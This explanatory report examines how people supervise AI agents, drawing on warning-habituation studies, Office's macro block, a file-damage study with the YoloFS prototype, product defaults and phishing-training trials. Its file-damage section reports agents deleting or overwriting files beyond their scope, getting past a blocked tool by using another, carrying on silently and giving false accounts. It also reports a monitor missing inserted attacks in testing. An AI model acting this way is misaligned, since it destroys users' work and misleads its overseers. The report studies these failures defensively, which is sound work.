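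Before each installation, the store listed the app's permissions. Participants were told to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. They had to pass a quiz on these rules before they started. One group always saw the same warning design, while the other saw a design that changed each time, with 16 variations, half of them animated.

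Students who saw a fixed warning and those who saw a changing one both rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start. By the end of the three weeks, the fixed-warning group rejected 55%, while the changing-warning group rejected 76%. The analysis covered 102 students, who saw an average of about five warnings each weekday. About a third of those warnings listed a risky permission.

The students still remembered the rules and cared about the risks. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the four risky permissions at 6.03 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.97 for the harmless ones. Impatience may explain part of the decline, since anyone who rejected an app had to find another to complete the day's task. But both groups had to do this, so impatience does not explain why the changing warning worked better.

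Students were also more likely to reject a risky app after at least a day without a warning. In a separate part of the study, which combined brain imaging with eye tracking over five days, attention partly recovered between days, but not enough to offset the overall decline. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, found that warnings that varied kept their advantage throughout a five-day experiment.

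It is unclear how well changing the design of warnings would work for agents. People's attention declined within three weeks when they saw five warnings a day, and an agent can produce dozens of prompts in a single task. People might tire of a constantly changing design or learn to ignore the changes. Even if the changes keep people looking, they add no information about the action.

### Drawing attention to the detail that matters

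An agent's prompts can look almost identical even when they concern very different actions. The bookkeeper might approve ten emails to the owner and then see an eleventh prompt with the same layout and a stranger's address. Vance and colleagues summarise two experiments by Bravo-Lillo and others that resemble this situation. In the first, published in 2013, online workers saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its message changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In the second, from 2014, showing the box more often cut the share of people who noticed to about a third.

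One remedy is to make people deal with the important detail before they can continue. Felt and colleagues report that Bravo-Lillo's team improved people's decisions about installing software by adding small hurdles to the dialog box. They suggest that an extra step makes people look at a warning for longer and perhaps think about it.

An agent's software could require the bookkeeper to select the recipient's address before the "Send" button becomes active. It would have to reserve this step for unusual cases, such as a new recipient, because people would soon do it out of habit if every email required it. The installation experiments do not show that people would recognise a wrong address once they looked at it. The software could help by pointing out when the bookkeeper has never written to an address before.

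Varying the position of a warning's buttons is a simpler way to break the habit. In a 2007 experiment by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón, also summarised by Vance and colleagues, people were less likely to ignore a warning in risky situations when the buttons appeared in random positions. The researchers attributed this to reduced habituation but did not measure habituation directly.

### Padlocks and company names

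Browsers have also used cues in the address bar that reassure people about a site without interrupting them. The best known is the padlock, which indicates a private connection. It does not show that the site is legitimate, because a phishing site can have a private connection too.

Akhawe and Felt review several small laboratory studies of browser security cues. Whalen and Inkpen asked 16 people to browse normally and tracked their eyes, and none looked at the padlock. Friedman and others showed people pictures of websites, and many could not reliably tell whether the connection was secure.

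Some website owners obtained a special certificate by passing a background check, and browsers then displayed the company's name or coloured the address bar green. When Jackson and others asked 27 people to sort 12 websites into genuine and fake, the certificates did not help them spot the fakes. Egelman and colleagues add that participants in this study became less suspicious of fake sites that showed no warning after reading a help file. In a follow-up by Sobey and others, none of 28 people clicked on the certificate indicator, and it had no effect on their decisions.

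These studies are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but there is good reason to expect such cues to fail, because people on a fake site have to notice that something is missing. This is difficult even when the cue is personal. A login system called SiteKey showed users a picture they had chosen, so that they could recognise the real site. Egelman and colleagues cite a study in which 92% of participants still entered their password when the correct picture was absent. Some people had refused to take part because of privacy concerns, so the participants may have been less cautious than average.

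Designers of agents could easily repeat this mistake. The bookkeeper could learn something about a connector's publisher from a "verified" badge, but nothing about the invoices the connector delivers, and few people would notice if the badge disappeared. A reassuring symbol can also do harm, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspected when green check marks appeared beside an agent's wrong answers.

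### What an agent's prompt can show

The main displays for agents differ in how much they tell the user. If the bookkeeper's agent were about to email the summary, they might look like this:

| Display | What the bookkeeper might see | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | "Allow this action?" | Almost everything |
| Raw command | The name of the mail tool, followed by the address and message as code | Anything the bookkeeper cannot read or does not have time to decode |
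| Plain-language consequence | "Email the summary to an address you have not used before" | False details in the summary |
| Preview of the result | The finished email, with its recipient and full text | Bank details that look normal but are wrong |
| Plan summary | "Read the invoices, sort them and email a summary to the owner" | Anything the agent encounters later |
| Source label | "Bank details from a new PDF; they differ from your records" | A dishonest document from a familiar supplier |

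*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compared 21 agent products using documentation and other public sources available in April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent was working. Some approval prompts, such as the default in Manus, gave hardly any context. Claude Code showed the raw command by default, which programmers can often judge but most other people cannot.

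The approval requests that showed users the most information were the rarest. Claude Code previewed file edits with the proposed changes marked, and the programming agent Devin presented a plan for approval. But most prompts concerned a single command, and these usually showed the least information. A user could therefore see every changed word before approving an edit to a document, but only a line of code before approving an action with wider consequences.

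Wang and colleagues compared designs but did not test whether any of them led to better decisions. In the browser research, simpler text barely changed what people did, so plainer wording alone may not achieve much.

A preview lets people check the result directly. The bookkeeper doesn't need to understand mail tools to notice that an email has the wrong recipient or total. But people may skim a long preview, so the software would have to highlight whatever is new or unusual. A plan is shorter, but it comes before the agent has read the files.

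None of the 21 products labelled information by how trustworthy its source was, although eight academic papers proposed ways to do so. Some of these proposals would take users little effort, so Wang and colleagues doubt that effort is the main obstacle. They suggest that people don't naturally think of data sources as more or less trustworthy, even though they can judge whether an action is risky.

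People who receive suspicious emails pay close attention to the sender, and many are more willing to click a link from a friend. Academic proposals use technical labels that can track secrecy and reliability through every step of a task. People may struggle with these labels but still understand "this came from an email by someone you don't know". Wang and colleagues recommend starting with a simple distinction between trusted and untrusted sources.

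A simple label could also mislead. If it marked everything in the bookkeeper's own folder as trusted, that would include a stranger's invoice saved there. A useful label would have to show who wrote the information, which the software may not know.

### PrivWeb: highlighting what an agent can see

PrivWeb, an add-on for agents that operate websites, has been through a small test with users. Zhang and colleagues built it after interviewing people about what they think agents can see. It uses a language model on the user's own computer to find private information on a page before the agent collects it.

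PrivWeb highlights private details on the page. It lists the less sensitive ones in a side panel, where the user can change what the agent receives while the agent keeps working. The default settings favour privacy. For highly sensitive information, PrivWeb pauses the agent and asks the user to allow or deny access. A log shows when the agent is waiting for a decision.

This combines two ideas from the browser research by interrupting people only for serious matters and pointing to the exact information at stake. For example, a delivery address and a password field on the same page would not prompt equally urgent questions.

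In a laboratory study, 14 people used PrivWeb for travel, shopping, entertainment and finding information. The researchers compared it with one version that gave no notice or control and another that gave notice without control. Participants perceived less privacy risk with PrivWeb and were more satisfied overall, without more mental effort.

Feeling safer is useful only if the protection works. In a technical test, PrivWeb detected private information with an average accuracy of 75.4%. Its accuracy was 100% for some types, including addresses and health information, so it must have been much lower for others. A user who sees several details highlighted could reasonably assume that the rest of the page contains nothing private. HAT-Lab's warnings made some people trust AI more even when those people had missed the attack, and PrivWeb could have a similar effect when it misses something.

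PrivWeb can keep a card number from an agent, but it was not built to reveal that a hidden instruction has changed what the agent is doing. The study had 14 participants and used short tasks, so it cannot show whether people would still read the pause screen after weeks of use.

The measured effects of the main cues are as follows:

| Cue | Measured effect | People and setting | Evidence from agents? |
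|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up that does not interrupt | 9 of 10 people entered details on a fake site, the same as with no warning | Egelman and colleagues: adults in a laboratory | No |
| Interrupting phishing warning | 0 of 20 entered details with Firefox's warning, 9 of 20 with Internet Explorer's | Egelman and colleagues: adults in a laboratory | No |
| Full-page malware or phishing warning | People turned back from 77% to 93% of warnings | Akhawe and Felt: real Chrome and Firefox users | No |
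| Simpler text | People turned back from 32.1% of warnings, compared with 30.9% | Felt and colleagues: users of Chrome's test releases | No |
| Prominent safe button and hidden link to continue | 58.3%, compared with 32.1% for the same text in the old design | Felt and colleagues: users of Chrome's test releases | No |
| Warning that changes its appearance | Students rejected 76% of risky apps after three weeks, compared with 55% | Vance and colleagues: 102 students on their own phones | No |
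| Padlock | None of 16 people looked at it | Whalen and Inkpen: laboratory | No |
| Company name in the address bar | No help in spotting fake sites | Jackson and others: 27 people in a laboratory | No |
| Interrupting alert about an agent's output | People noticed 25.0% of attacks, compared with 8.6% with a one-time notice | HAT-Lab: 303 mostly well-educated adults in a simulated workplace | Yes |
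| Checklist with assumptions and links to evidence | People judged 77.1% of answers correctly, compared with 72.9% | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: 12 technology company employees | Yes |
| Highlights, with a pause for highly sensitive data | Lower perceived privacy risk, with no extra mental effort | Zhang and colleagues: 14 people in a laboratory | Yes |

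## Which defaults protect people without asking them?

A default is the setting that applies when the user chooses nothing, so it can protect people who would miss or ignore a warning. For example, a bookkeeper may wrongly believe that documents can't harm a computer. That mistake does no damage if the software already stops documents from running code, because the bookkeeper doesn't have to judge the risk.

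The best-documented example predates AI agents. In 2022, Microsoft began blocking macros, the small programs inside Office files, when the files came from the internet. Many offices use macros to automate routine work, but criminals used them to install malicious software.

### How Microsoft blocked macros

Before the change, someone who opened an emailed spreadsheet containing macros saw a security warning with an "Enable content" button, and one click ran the macros. Attackers wrote documents that persuaded people to click, usually by pretending that important contents would not appear otherwise.

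The new message says that Microsoft has blocked the macros, and its only button is "Learn More", which opens an explanation. To run the macros anyway, people have to open the file's properties and tick "Unblock".

To apply this rule, Office has to know where a file came from. Windows attaches a hidden tag, the Mark of the Web, to browser downloads and email attachments. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* sets out what happens when someone opens a marked file that contains macros:

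1. If the file is in a folder designated as trusted, the macros run.
2. If a trusted publisher has digitally signed the macros, they run.
3. If the organisation has its own rule about macros, Office follows it.
4. If the user enabled macros in this file before the change, they run.
5. In all other cases, Office blocks them.

Office checks the mark, which records a file's origin, and doesn't examine what the macros do. The mark is much like the source labels that Wang and colleagues found missing from agent products, but the software reads it, so the user doesn't have to know it exists.

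The mark can also be missing. Drives in the older FAT32 format cannot store it. Files that Microsoft's OneDrive synchronises to a computer don't have it, and neither do files in a synchronised Desktop or Documents folder. The block applies only to Office on Windows, so it doesn't protect people who use Office on a Mac, on a phone or on the web.

### What attackers did next

Most figures on the results come from companies that sell security products and count the attacks they detect. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) reports that criminals' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. The drop came before most users had the new default, which reached the main version of Office on 27 July 2022. Microsoft had announced restrictions on an older type of Excel macro in October 2021 and on the main type in February 2022,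 and Proofpoint believes attackers changed their methods in response. The exact percentage means little because a few large criminal groups can change such counts considerably.

The decline continued after the rollout. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Proofpoint saw almost 700 campaigns with the main type of macro in 2021 and hardly any by 2023. IBM, which also sells security services, recorded 93% less spam carrying such documents in 2023 than in 2022. The trend is more credible because two companies found it in different data.

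Attackers moved to other kinds of files. Proofpoint counted nearly 175% more campaigns that used Windows shortcuts or container files, which hold other files inside them. Some containers also bypassed the Mark of the Web, because Windows marked the container but not the document inside it. According to GBHackers, a security news site, Microsoft fixed this for one common type of container in November 2022. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2022) also warned in June 2022 that criminals were turning to shortcuts, disk images and web page attachments.

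In early 2023, criminals began hiding malicious files in documents for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. Microsoft responded with another default, which blocked 120 types of embedded file in OneNote from April, as Palo Alto Networks' *The Adventures of Malicious OneNote Attachments in Cortex XDR Land* (2023) describes. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* found that attackers kept experimenting and that no single method replaced macros.

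Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that between April and June 2026, 94% to 96% of attacks with a malicious attachment or similar payload aimed to steal login details, while 4% to 6% delivered malicious software. Web page files made up 38% of these payloads, PDFs 27% and Word documents 9%. The macro block probably contributed to the shift toward password theft, but it can't explain all of it, since passwords became more valuable as people moved their work online.

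Other attackers persuade people to run malicious code themselves. In a technique called ClickFix, they use a fake error message or job application to get the victim to copy a command and paste it into Windows. Microsoft (2025) found that attackers got in through ClickFix in 47% of the attacks its security team notified customers about over the previous year, and through phishing in 35%. A rule about macros can't stop ClickFix, because no Office document is involved. Microsoft (2026) still lists ClickFix as a common way to exploit people.

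The macro block therefore closed one route very effectively, but these figures measure attackers' attempts, so they don't show how many people it saved from harm. Someone who didn't fall for a macro in 2023 may have typed their password into a fake login page instead.

A default can also help attackers. Email and calendar programs often add invitations automatically, which can put a malicious link on the recipient's calendar before they have opened anything. Attacks with calendar files nearly quadrupled in June 2026, though they were still a small share of the total.

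### How agents damage files

Blocking macros was possible because most people never need a macro from a stranger. A safe default is harder to choose for an agent, because the actions that cause damage, such as moving, changing and deleting files, are often the ones the user asked for.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined how such damage happens. The title refers to "YOLO mode", a nickname for letting an agent act without approval. The researchers collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about 13 programming agents. Most (205) came from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a government database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destruction.

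Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a weakness without showing that it had any effect. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the whole set, and then reviewed its work.

Each report could have several causes:

| Cause | Reports (of 290) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose a wrong action | 130 | An agent deleted files it was supposed to archive |
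| The model didn't follow the user's instructions | 56 | The instruction had dropped out of the context during a long session |
| The model obeyed a prompt injection | 21 | Text on a web page made an agent leak secrets |
| The product's protections failed | 147 | An agent that couldn't delete a file with one tool used another |
| The product's rules were too loose or too strict | 130 | An agent could overwrite any file in the project |
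| The user's review failed | 105 | The user had turned off prompts, or couldn't tell what a command would do |

User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what would happen to the files; a few involved both. Even if better prompts had prevented all 31, most of the damage would still have occurred.

Prompt injection appeared in only 7% of the reports, though the true share could be higher because people can't report attacks they never notice. Most damage resulted from ordinary mistakes. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's whole home folder, which "~" also stands for. A default that guarded only against attackers would have missed most of the reported cases.

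In the 207 reports of harm or a demonstrated attack, agents overwrote or corrupted files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. Where reports showed whether the user could recover, 23% of users had lost everything affected and 17% had lost part of it. Agents often failed to warn users. Where reports showed how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account of events in 11%.

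These figures don't measure how often agents damage files, because nobody counted the sessions that went well. People also have more reason to post about a disaster than a small mistake. Nearly all the users were programmers, who often keep earlier versions of their work, so a lay user with no backups might recover less.

### Making mistakes reversible

The researchers propose putting the protection in the file system, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files. A prompt can show only the command an agent wants to run, but the file system knows which files the command changed. Their prototype, YoloFS, works in three ways:

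- **Holding changes back.** When the agent changes, deletes or renames a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the new version. At the end, the user sees a list of changes and decides whether to apply them, which the agent cannot do itself.
- **Letting the agent go back.** After each command, YoloFS saves the state of the files and shows the agent what changed. An agent that notices a mistake can return to an earlier state and try something else.
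- **Asking before sensitive access.** Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS stops the agent before it opens a protected file and asks the user. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses.

The refusal is a protective default because a user who does nothing is safe. With an ordinary permission prompt, the agent waits for an answer, which gives an impatient user a reason to click "Allow". YoloFS asks less often, but some of that temptation remains because a refused request may also hold up the work.

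The researchers tested Claude Code with YoloFS and compared it with four programming agents that didn't have YoloFS. In 11 tasks, a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Another 112 tasks involved simple operations such as copying or moving a file.

| Agent | 11 tasks with hidden damage | Success in 112 routine tasks | Average requests to the user in routine tasks |
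|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Agent undid 8; user could still reject 3 | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | Damage in 10; asked the user in 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | Asked the user in all 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | Damage in 10; asked the user in 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | Damage in 9; failed to run the command in 2 | 75% | 2.2 |

Codex's requests showed the command but not the damage it would do, so they might not have helped a real user. Claude Code did much better with YoloFS because the agent could see the results of a command. For example, when a supposed formatting tool rewrote two files and deleted two others, the agent reversed the changes, read the tool's code and concluded that it was destructive.

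In the other three tasks, Claude Code detected the changes but classified them as normal. One installation script replaced the user's settings with standard ones, which the agent labelled "safe and expected". YoloFS kept the old settings until the user decided, but in the evaluation no people took part, and a program operated the agents and approved every request. The experiment therefore shows that YoloFS made the damage reversible, but it didn't test whether a person would have noticed the damage in the list of changes. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people missed most of the defects that no automatic check revealed.

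The bookkeeper can't use YoloFS, a research prototype for Linux, but the same idea would suit their task. If the agent overwrote an invoice, they could restore the original after noticing the mistake, without having to predict it from a prompt. Nobody can take back an email once it is sent, so software would have to delay it or ask first.

### Which protections are on in Claude Cowork?

Claude Cowork has several protections that apply unless the user changes something. They differ in how much they ask of the user.

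Isolation protects users without requiring them to understand or decide anything. The agent's code runs on Anthropic's servers, so a badly written script for sorting invoices can't infect a bookkeeper's computer or reach the firm's network. This protection doesn't cover some add-ons, which include programs that run on the user's own computer with the same permissions as any other program.

With the folder limit, the user makes one decision in advance, which folder to connect, and the agent's file tools then cannot reach the rest of the computer. In the study of file damage, 42% of the reports of harm or a demonstrated attack involved files outside the project folder, which suggests that such a limit could prevent a good deal of damage. The limit does not protect files inside the folder. Anthropic recommends a separate working folder for the agent and backups of important files, but the user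 has to set these up.

People do have to judge the risk when they see the prompt before permanent deletion. The prompt will probably appear rarely enough for people to read it, but it doesn't cover overwriting, which was slightly more common than deletion in the reports. If the agent saved its summary over last year's accounts, the bookkeeper would lose them without seeing a deletion prompt.

Blocking review, the automated check in Auto mode, also asks nothing of the user in most cases. Anthropic made it the default in Claude Code for individual subscribers and small teams on 14 August 2026, after a study in which the check caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. On 22 October, the company announced that most Claude apps would get the same default the following week. People who had already set a different default in Claude Code kept it, and large organisations got notice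 before any change.

In Claude Code's Auto mode, the user can't simply overrule the check for some actions. The check is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so someone who wants to do this has to leave Auto mode or run the command themselves, much as an Office user has to open a file's properties to unblock a macro. Auto mode also sets aside any earlier rule so broad that it would let the agent run almost anything.

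The check still misses some attacks. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming work. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. These attacks were deliberately difficult, so the figures don't apply to everyday use, and they cover only programming. Anthropic has used the findings to strengthen Auto mode in its other products, but this is weak evidence of how well the check would work on an email about invoices.

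Screen control is the largest gap in these defaults, because neither the folder limit nor the deletion prompt covers it. If the bookkeeper approved the computer's file manager, the agent could use it to delete documents anywhere. Clicking a link in an approved program can also open a program the user never approved.

Users can create a further gap by setting connector tools to "Always allow", which exempts most of those tools from the automated check. Such gaps are more serious in scheduled tasks, which can run while the user's computer is off and nobody is there to notice an odd step. Anthropic advises against using scheduled tasks to send messages or make purchases.

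### Defaults at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI relies more on confirmations and optional modes in its consumer products. Its agents often ask before important actions, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. In its browser, Atlas, the user can choose a logged-out mode, which keeps the agent away from accounts it doesn't need. Both protections depend on the user, who has to read the confirmations carefully and remember to turn on logged-out mode.

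The strictest setting is Lockdown Mode, which is optional and limits or turns off features that connect ChatGPT to the web or other services. OpenAI introduced it for large organisations in February 2026 and began bringing it to personal accounts on 4 June, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026).

The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* explains that the mode closes most of the routes by which data could reach an attacker, but that malicious instructions in an uploaded PDF can still influence an answer. Of the two conditions for harm, the mode limits what the agent can do but not most of what it reads, so false bank details could still reach the bookkeeper's summary. OpenAI warns that connected apps may still let data out.

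Lockdown Mode is optional, so it protects people who already know they are at risk. A bookkeeper who thinks attacks happen when they click something has no reason to look for the setting. The macro block was on by default, so it protected even people who had never heard of macros.

For programming agents, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* allows a comparison between four companies. It records the defaults as they were in spring 2026, before Anthropic changed Claude Code's:

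| Product | Changing files in the project | Files outside the project | Sandbox for commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Asks | Asks | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Allows | Asks before reading; refuses changes | On, but can ask to run a command without it |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Asks | Refuses | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Copilot in VS Code (Microsoft) | Asks | Refuses | Off unless the user turns it on |

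The file rules in the two middle columns apply only to each product's own file tools. They don't cover typed commands, which an agent can often use to do the same thing. Reports describe agents that couldn't open a file with the normal tool and then read it with a command. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files a command can reach. Without one, an agent may still be able to do what the table says it "refuses" to do.

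OpenAI's default let the agent work freely in the project but ran its commands in a sandbox. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft left the sandbox off by default and had the agent ask for approval more often. For a user who approves most prompts without reading them, OpenAI's default should protect files outside the project better, and the other companies' extra prompts would add little protection. These defaults don't show what Google and Microsoft chose for their consumer agents, which have different users and tasks.

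### What protective defaults cost

A strict default gets in the way of legitimate work. Many businesses depended on macros, and Microsoft withdrew its default block on macros from the web in early July 2022. Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* (2022) quotes the company as acting "based on feedback". Some customers had complained, but security experts then criticised the withdrawal, according to The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block*, and the block returned within weeks.

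Protective defaults can also keep agents from doing useful work. On the routine tasks used to test YoloFS, Google's agent completed only 55% of the tasks that involved files outside the project, mostly because its rules refused access. The other agents completed at least 97%. Sandboxes have also stopped programmers from testing or building their own software. Lockdown Mode removes most of ChatGPT's functions as an agent, so someone who wants ChatGPT to sort and send things can't use the mode.

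A default that blocks too much can leave people less safe than a milder one that they keep, because people who find a protection annoying may switch it off completely. One user of Cursor, a programming tool, turned off its protection against deletion so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Among Claude Code users, 62% had at some time bypassed the permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands.

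How much an exception covers also matters. Unblocking a document in Office affects only that document, while trusting a folder lets macros run in every file saved there. Microsoft advises people to use trusted folders sparingly. The bookkeeper could approve one email to a new accountant or set the sending tool to "Always allow", which would also cover an email to an attacker. Computer Weekly (2023) notes that attackers largely gave up on macros even though users can still enable them, so the extra steps in Office seem to have been about right.

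Automated review could reduce these drawbacks by blocking only some actions. At Gusto, a payroll software company that uses it for programming, about 10% of sessions included at least one blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful without slowing people down, but the figure doesn't measure how many of the blocked actions were harmless. Anthropic also reports that programmers who adopted Auto mode completed about 25% more changes to their code, though those who chose it may already have been more productive.

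Protective defaults might also give people less practice at judging risk. Someone whose software has always blocked dangerous files may not recognise one on a computer without that protection, or may assume anything the software allows is safe. HAT-Lab's participants sometimes trusted AI more after seeing a warning, which makes the second possibility plausible. But no study appears to have measured whether people with protective defaults become worse at judging files, links or an agent's actions.

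Fewer prompts could also have the opposite effect. Clicking through dozens a day is poor training in judging risk, since people rarely find out whether they were right, and seeing fewer could leave them more attention for the unusual ones. They would still need to recognise what is wrong with an unusual request, just as people still have to recognise a fake login page even though Office now blocks macros for them.

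## Can people be taught to use agents safely?

Employers have spent years teaching staff to recognise fake emails, and researchers have measured the results in real workplaces. The usual method is embedded training, in which the employer sends staff a harmless imitation of a phishing email. Anyone who falls for it immediately sees a page explaining the mistake and offering advice. No trial of similar size appears to exist for AI agents, so the phishing research is the best guide to what teaching can achieve.

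### Two large studies at work

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The employees received about one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. If they clicked the link, a fifth of them saw only an error page, and the rest saw one of four lessons: a page of general tips, an interactive exercise, or a version of either that used the email they had just fallen for.

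Training reduced the share of emails that people fell for by 1.7 percentage points on average. The difference was statistically significant, but the choice of email mattered far more. About 2% of recipients clicked in a message about their Outlook password, compared with 31% for one about vacation policy. A fake request to sign a document got clicks from 11.1% of untrained employees and about 10% of trained ones. An attacker might need only one click, and sending that request to 1,000 trained people would still produce about 100.

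All employees also had to take a security course every year. Those who had finished it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it long ago. Because everyone had to take the course, this result can't show how they would have done without it.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, found that embedded training could make people less careful. They sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees of a large company over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a training page if they entered a password or enabled macros in an attachment. This half made such mistakes 2,730 times, compared with 2,155 times for the other half.

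The training page may have given people a false sense of security. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. These figures are rough because only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited completed the questionnaire.

A short warning at the top of the email worked much better. Employees who saw one made 998 dangerous mistakes, compared with 2,994 in a group of about the same size that saw none. But the company added these warnings only to its own simulated emails, so employees could have learned that a warning always meant danger. Warnings that also appeared on harmless messages would probably be less effective.

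### Why the lessons did so little

Embedded training reaches only the people who fail a test. At UC San Diego Health, about 10% of recipients fell for a typical test email, so most employees got no lesson that month. But passing a test was weak evidence that someone didn't need training, since 56% clicked at least once during the study, and hundreds avoided seven emails before falling for the eighth.

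Most people who reached a lesson didn't read it. More than half of the visits lasted less than ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the lessons. They were just as likely to complete a repeat lesson as their first one, so boredom with repeated training doesn't explain the low completion rate. Ho and colleagues think people had other work to do and treated security as a secondary concern.

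Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to separate the effect of the lesson from that of being reminded about phishing. They sent three simulated emails to 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland. Some employees saw a lesson after a mistake. Others received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, which warned that a second mistake would mean compulsory training. A control group heard nothing. The results for people who fell for at least one email were:

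| After a mistake | People | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Immediate lesson | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning, then compulsory training after a second mistake | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |

Only one person who got the immediate lesson fell for all three emails, compared with ten in the control group, which partly favours training. But the warning worked about as well as the lesson, and the researchers concluded that people benefited from the reminder, not the lesson's contents. In interviews, even people who had failed at least two tests said the lesson had little new or useful in it. Offering chocolate for reporting phishing made no measurable difference.

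The study lasted only a few weeks, so it can't show how long a reminder keeps working. Ho and colleagues summarise earlier research in which people did better on security quizzes right after training but lost the improvement within four or five months.

### Evidence in favour of training

People who completed an interactive exercise at UC San Diego Health had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who left it unfinished. They may have been more conscientious to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because people who completed a page of tips showed no such improvement. But the interactive exercise took more effort to finish, so those who finished it may have been more conscientious than those who finished the tips.

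Laboratory studies give more encouraging results. Volunteers often get better at recognising phishing after training, which took 15 minutes in one study. Studies in real organisations have also reported improvements, but several had no randomly assigned control group, so people may have appeared to improve only because the later emails were easier to recognise.

People can probably learn to recognise phishing if they pay enough attention to the lesson, but employees seldom pay that much attention during ordinary work. Most phishing training also teaches people to examine a message before acting on it, and the bookkeeper who uses an agent may see only its summary of an invoice. People also can't learn from an attack that nobody notices. Simulated attacks such as those in HAT-Lab could provide the missing feedback, though nobody has tested whether this makes people safer later.

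### When ignoring advice makes sense

Some people ignore security advice because they don't believe attackers would target them. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that even well-informed people can have good reason to ignore it. He compared the time it takes to follow the advice with the losses it could prevent.

His main example is the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing. He assumed that each of 180 million American internet users spent one minute a day on this, and valued their time at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage:

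- **Cost:** 180 million people × 365 minutes a year × $14.50 an hour ≈ $15.9 billion
- **Maximum benefit:** all direct phishing losses in the United States, which Herley estimated at $60 million a year

The checks would cost about 265 times as much as the fraud. Preventing all of it would save the average user only 33 cents a year, less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage. Banks also refunded most victims, so users often had even less to gain.

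By the same reasoning, a precaution is worth taking if Δp × H is greater than c, where Δp is the reduction in the yearly chance of harm, H is the loss from that harm and c is the yearly burden of the precaution. For example, suppose an attack affects 1% of users each year and each victim loses ten hours. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, so a precaution that takes more than about one second a day takes more time than it saves.

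Supervising an agent can be expensive by this standard. In one simulated day, Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on permissions when they had to approve every action. At that pace, a daily user would spend more than 14 hours a year answering permission prompts, worth about $209 at Herley's hourly rate.

However, a loss that is small on average can still ruin one victim. Suppose the bookkeeper spends an hour a year checking suppliers' new bank details, which costs $30, and one false invoice could cost the firm $20,000. The check pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of that loss by more than 0.15 percentage points. These figures are invented, but they show why a rare check before a large payment can make sense when inspecting every web address daily does not. The firm may also be unable to recover a payment it made itself, so Herley's assumption about refunds may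 not apply.

The losses can also fall on people who had no part in the decision. Ho and colleagues cite more than 725 large breaches of American health data in 2023, covering over 133 million records. A patient can't prevent a hospital employee from clicking a link, and an employee who considers only their own time may take too little care. This is a good reason for employers to require effective precautions, but not a lesson that barely changes Δp, even if H is very large.

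Herley argued that each new security rule adds to a burden on users that advisers often disregard, though he didn't claim that security advice was useless. The US government's advice for home users contained 51 tips, each with at least a page of explanation. A list that long for AI agents would have the same problem.

### What vendors ask of users

Anthropic tells Claude Cowork users to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". It advises them to notice whether the agent opens files or websites they didn't mention, or does more than they asked, and to stop the task if something seems wrong. It doesn't expect them to check every command, but it recommends manual approval for sensitive accounts, unfamiliar tools and actions that are hard to undo.

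On the day Anthropic released Claude Cowork, Willison (2026) objected in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* that it was unfair to ask "regular non-programmer users" to watch for signs of prompt injection. Willison, a programmer who often writes about these attacks, also credited Anthropic with honesty, since no company can guarantee that its filters will stop every future attack. He admitted that he habitually ran Claude Code with its permission checks turned off, so knowing about the danger doesn't necessarily make people cautious.

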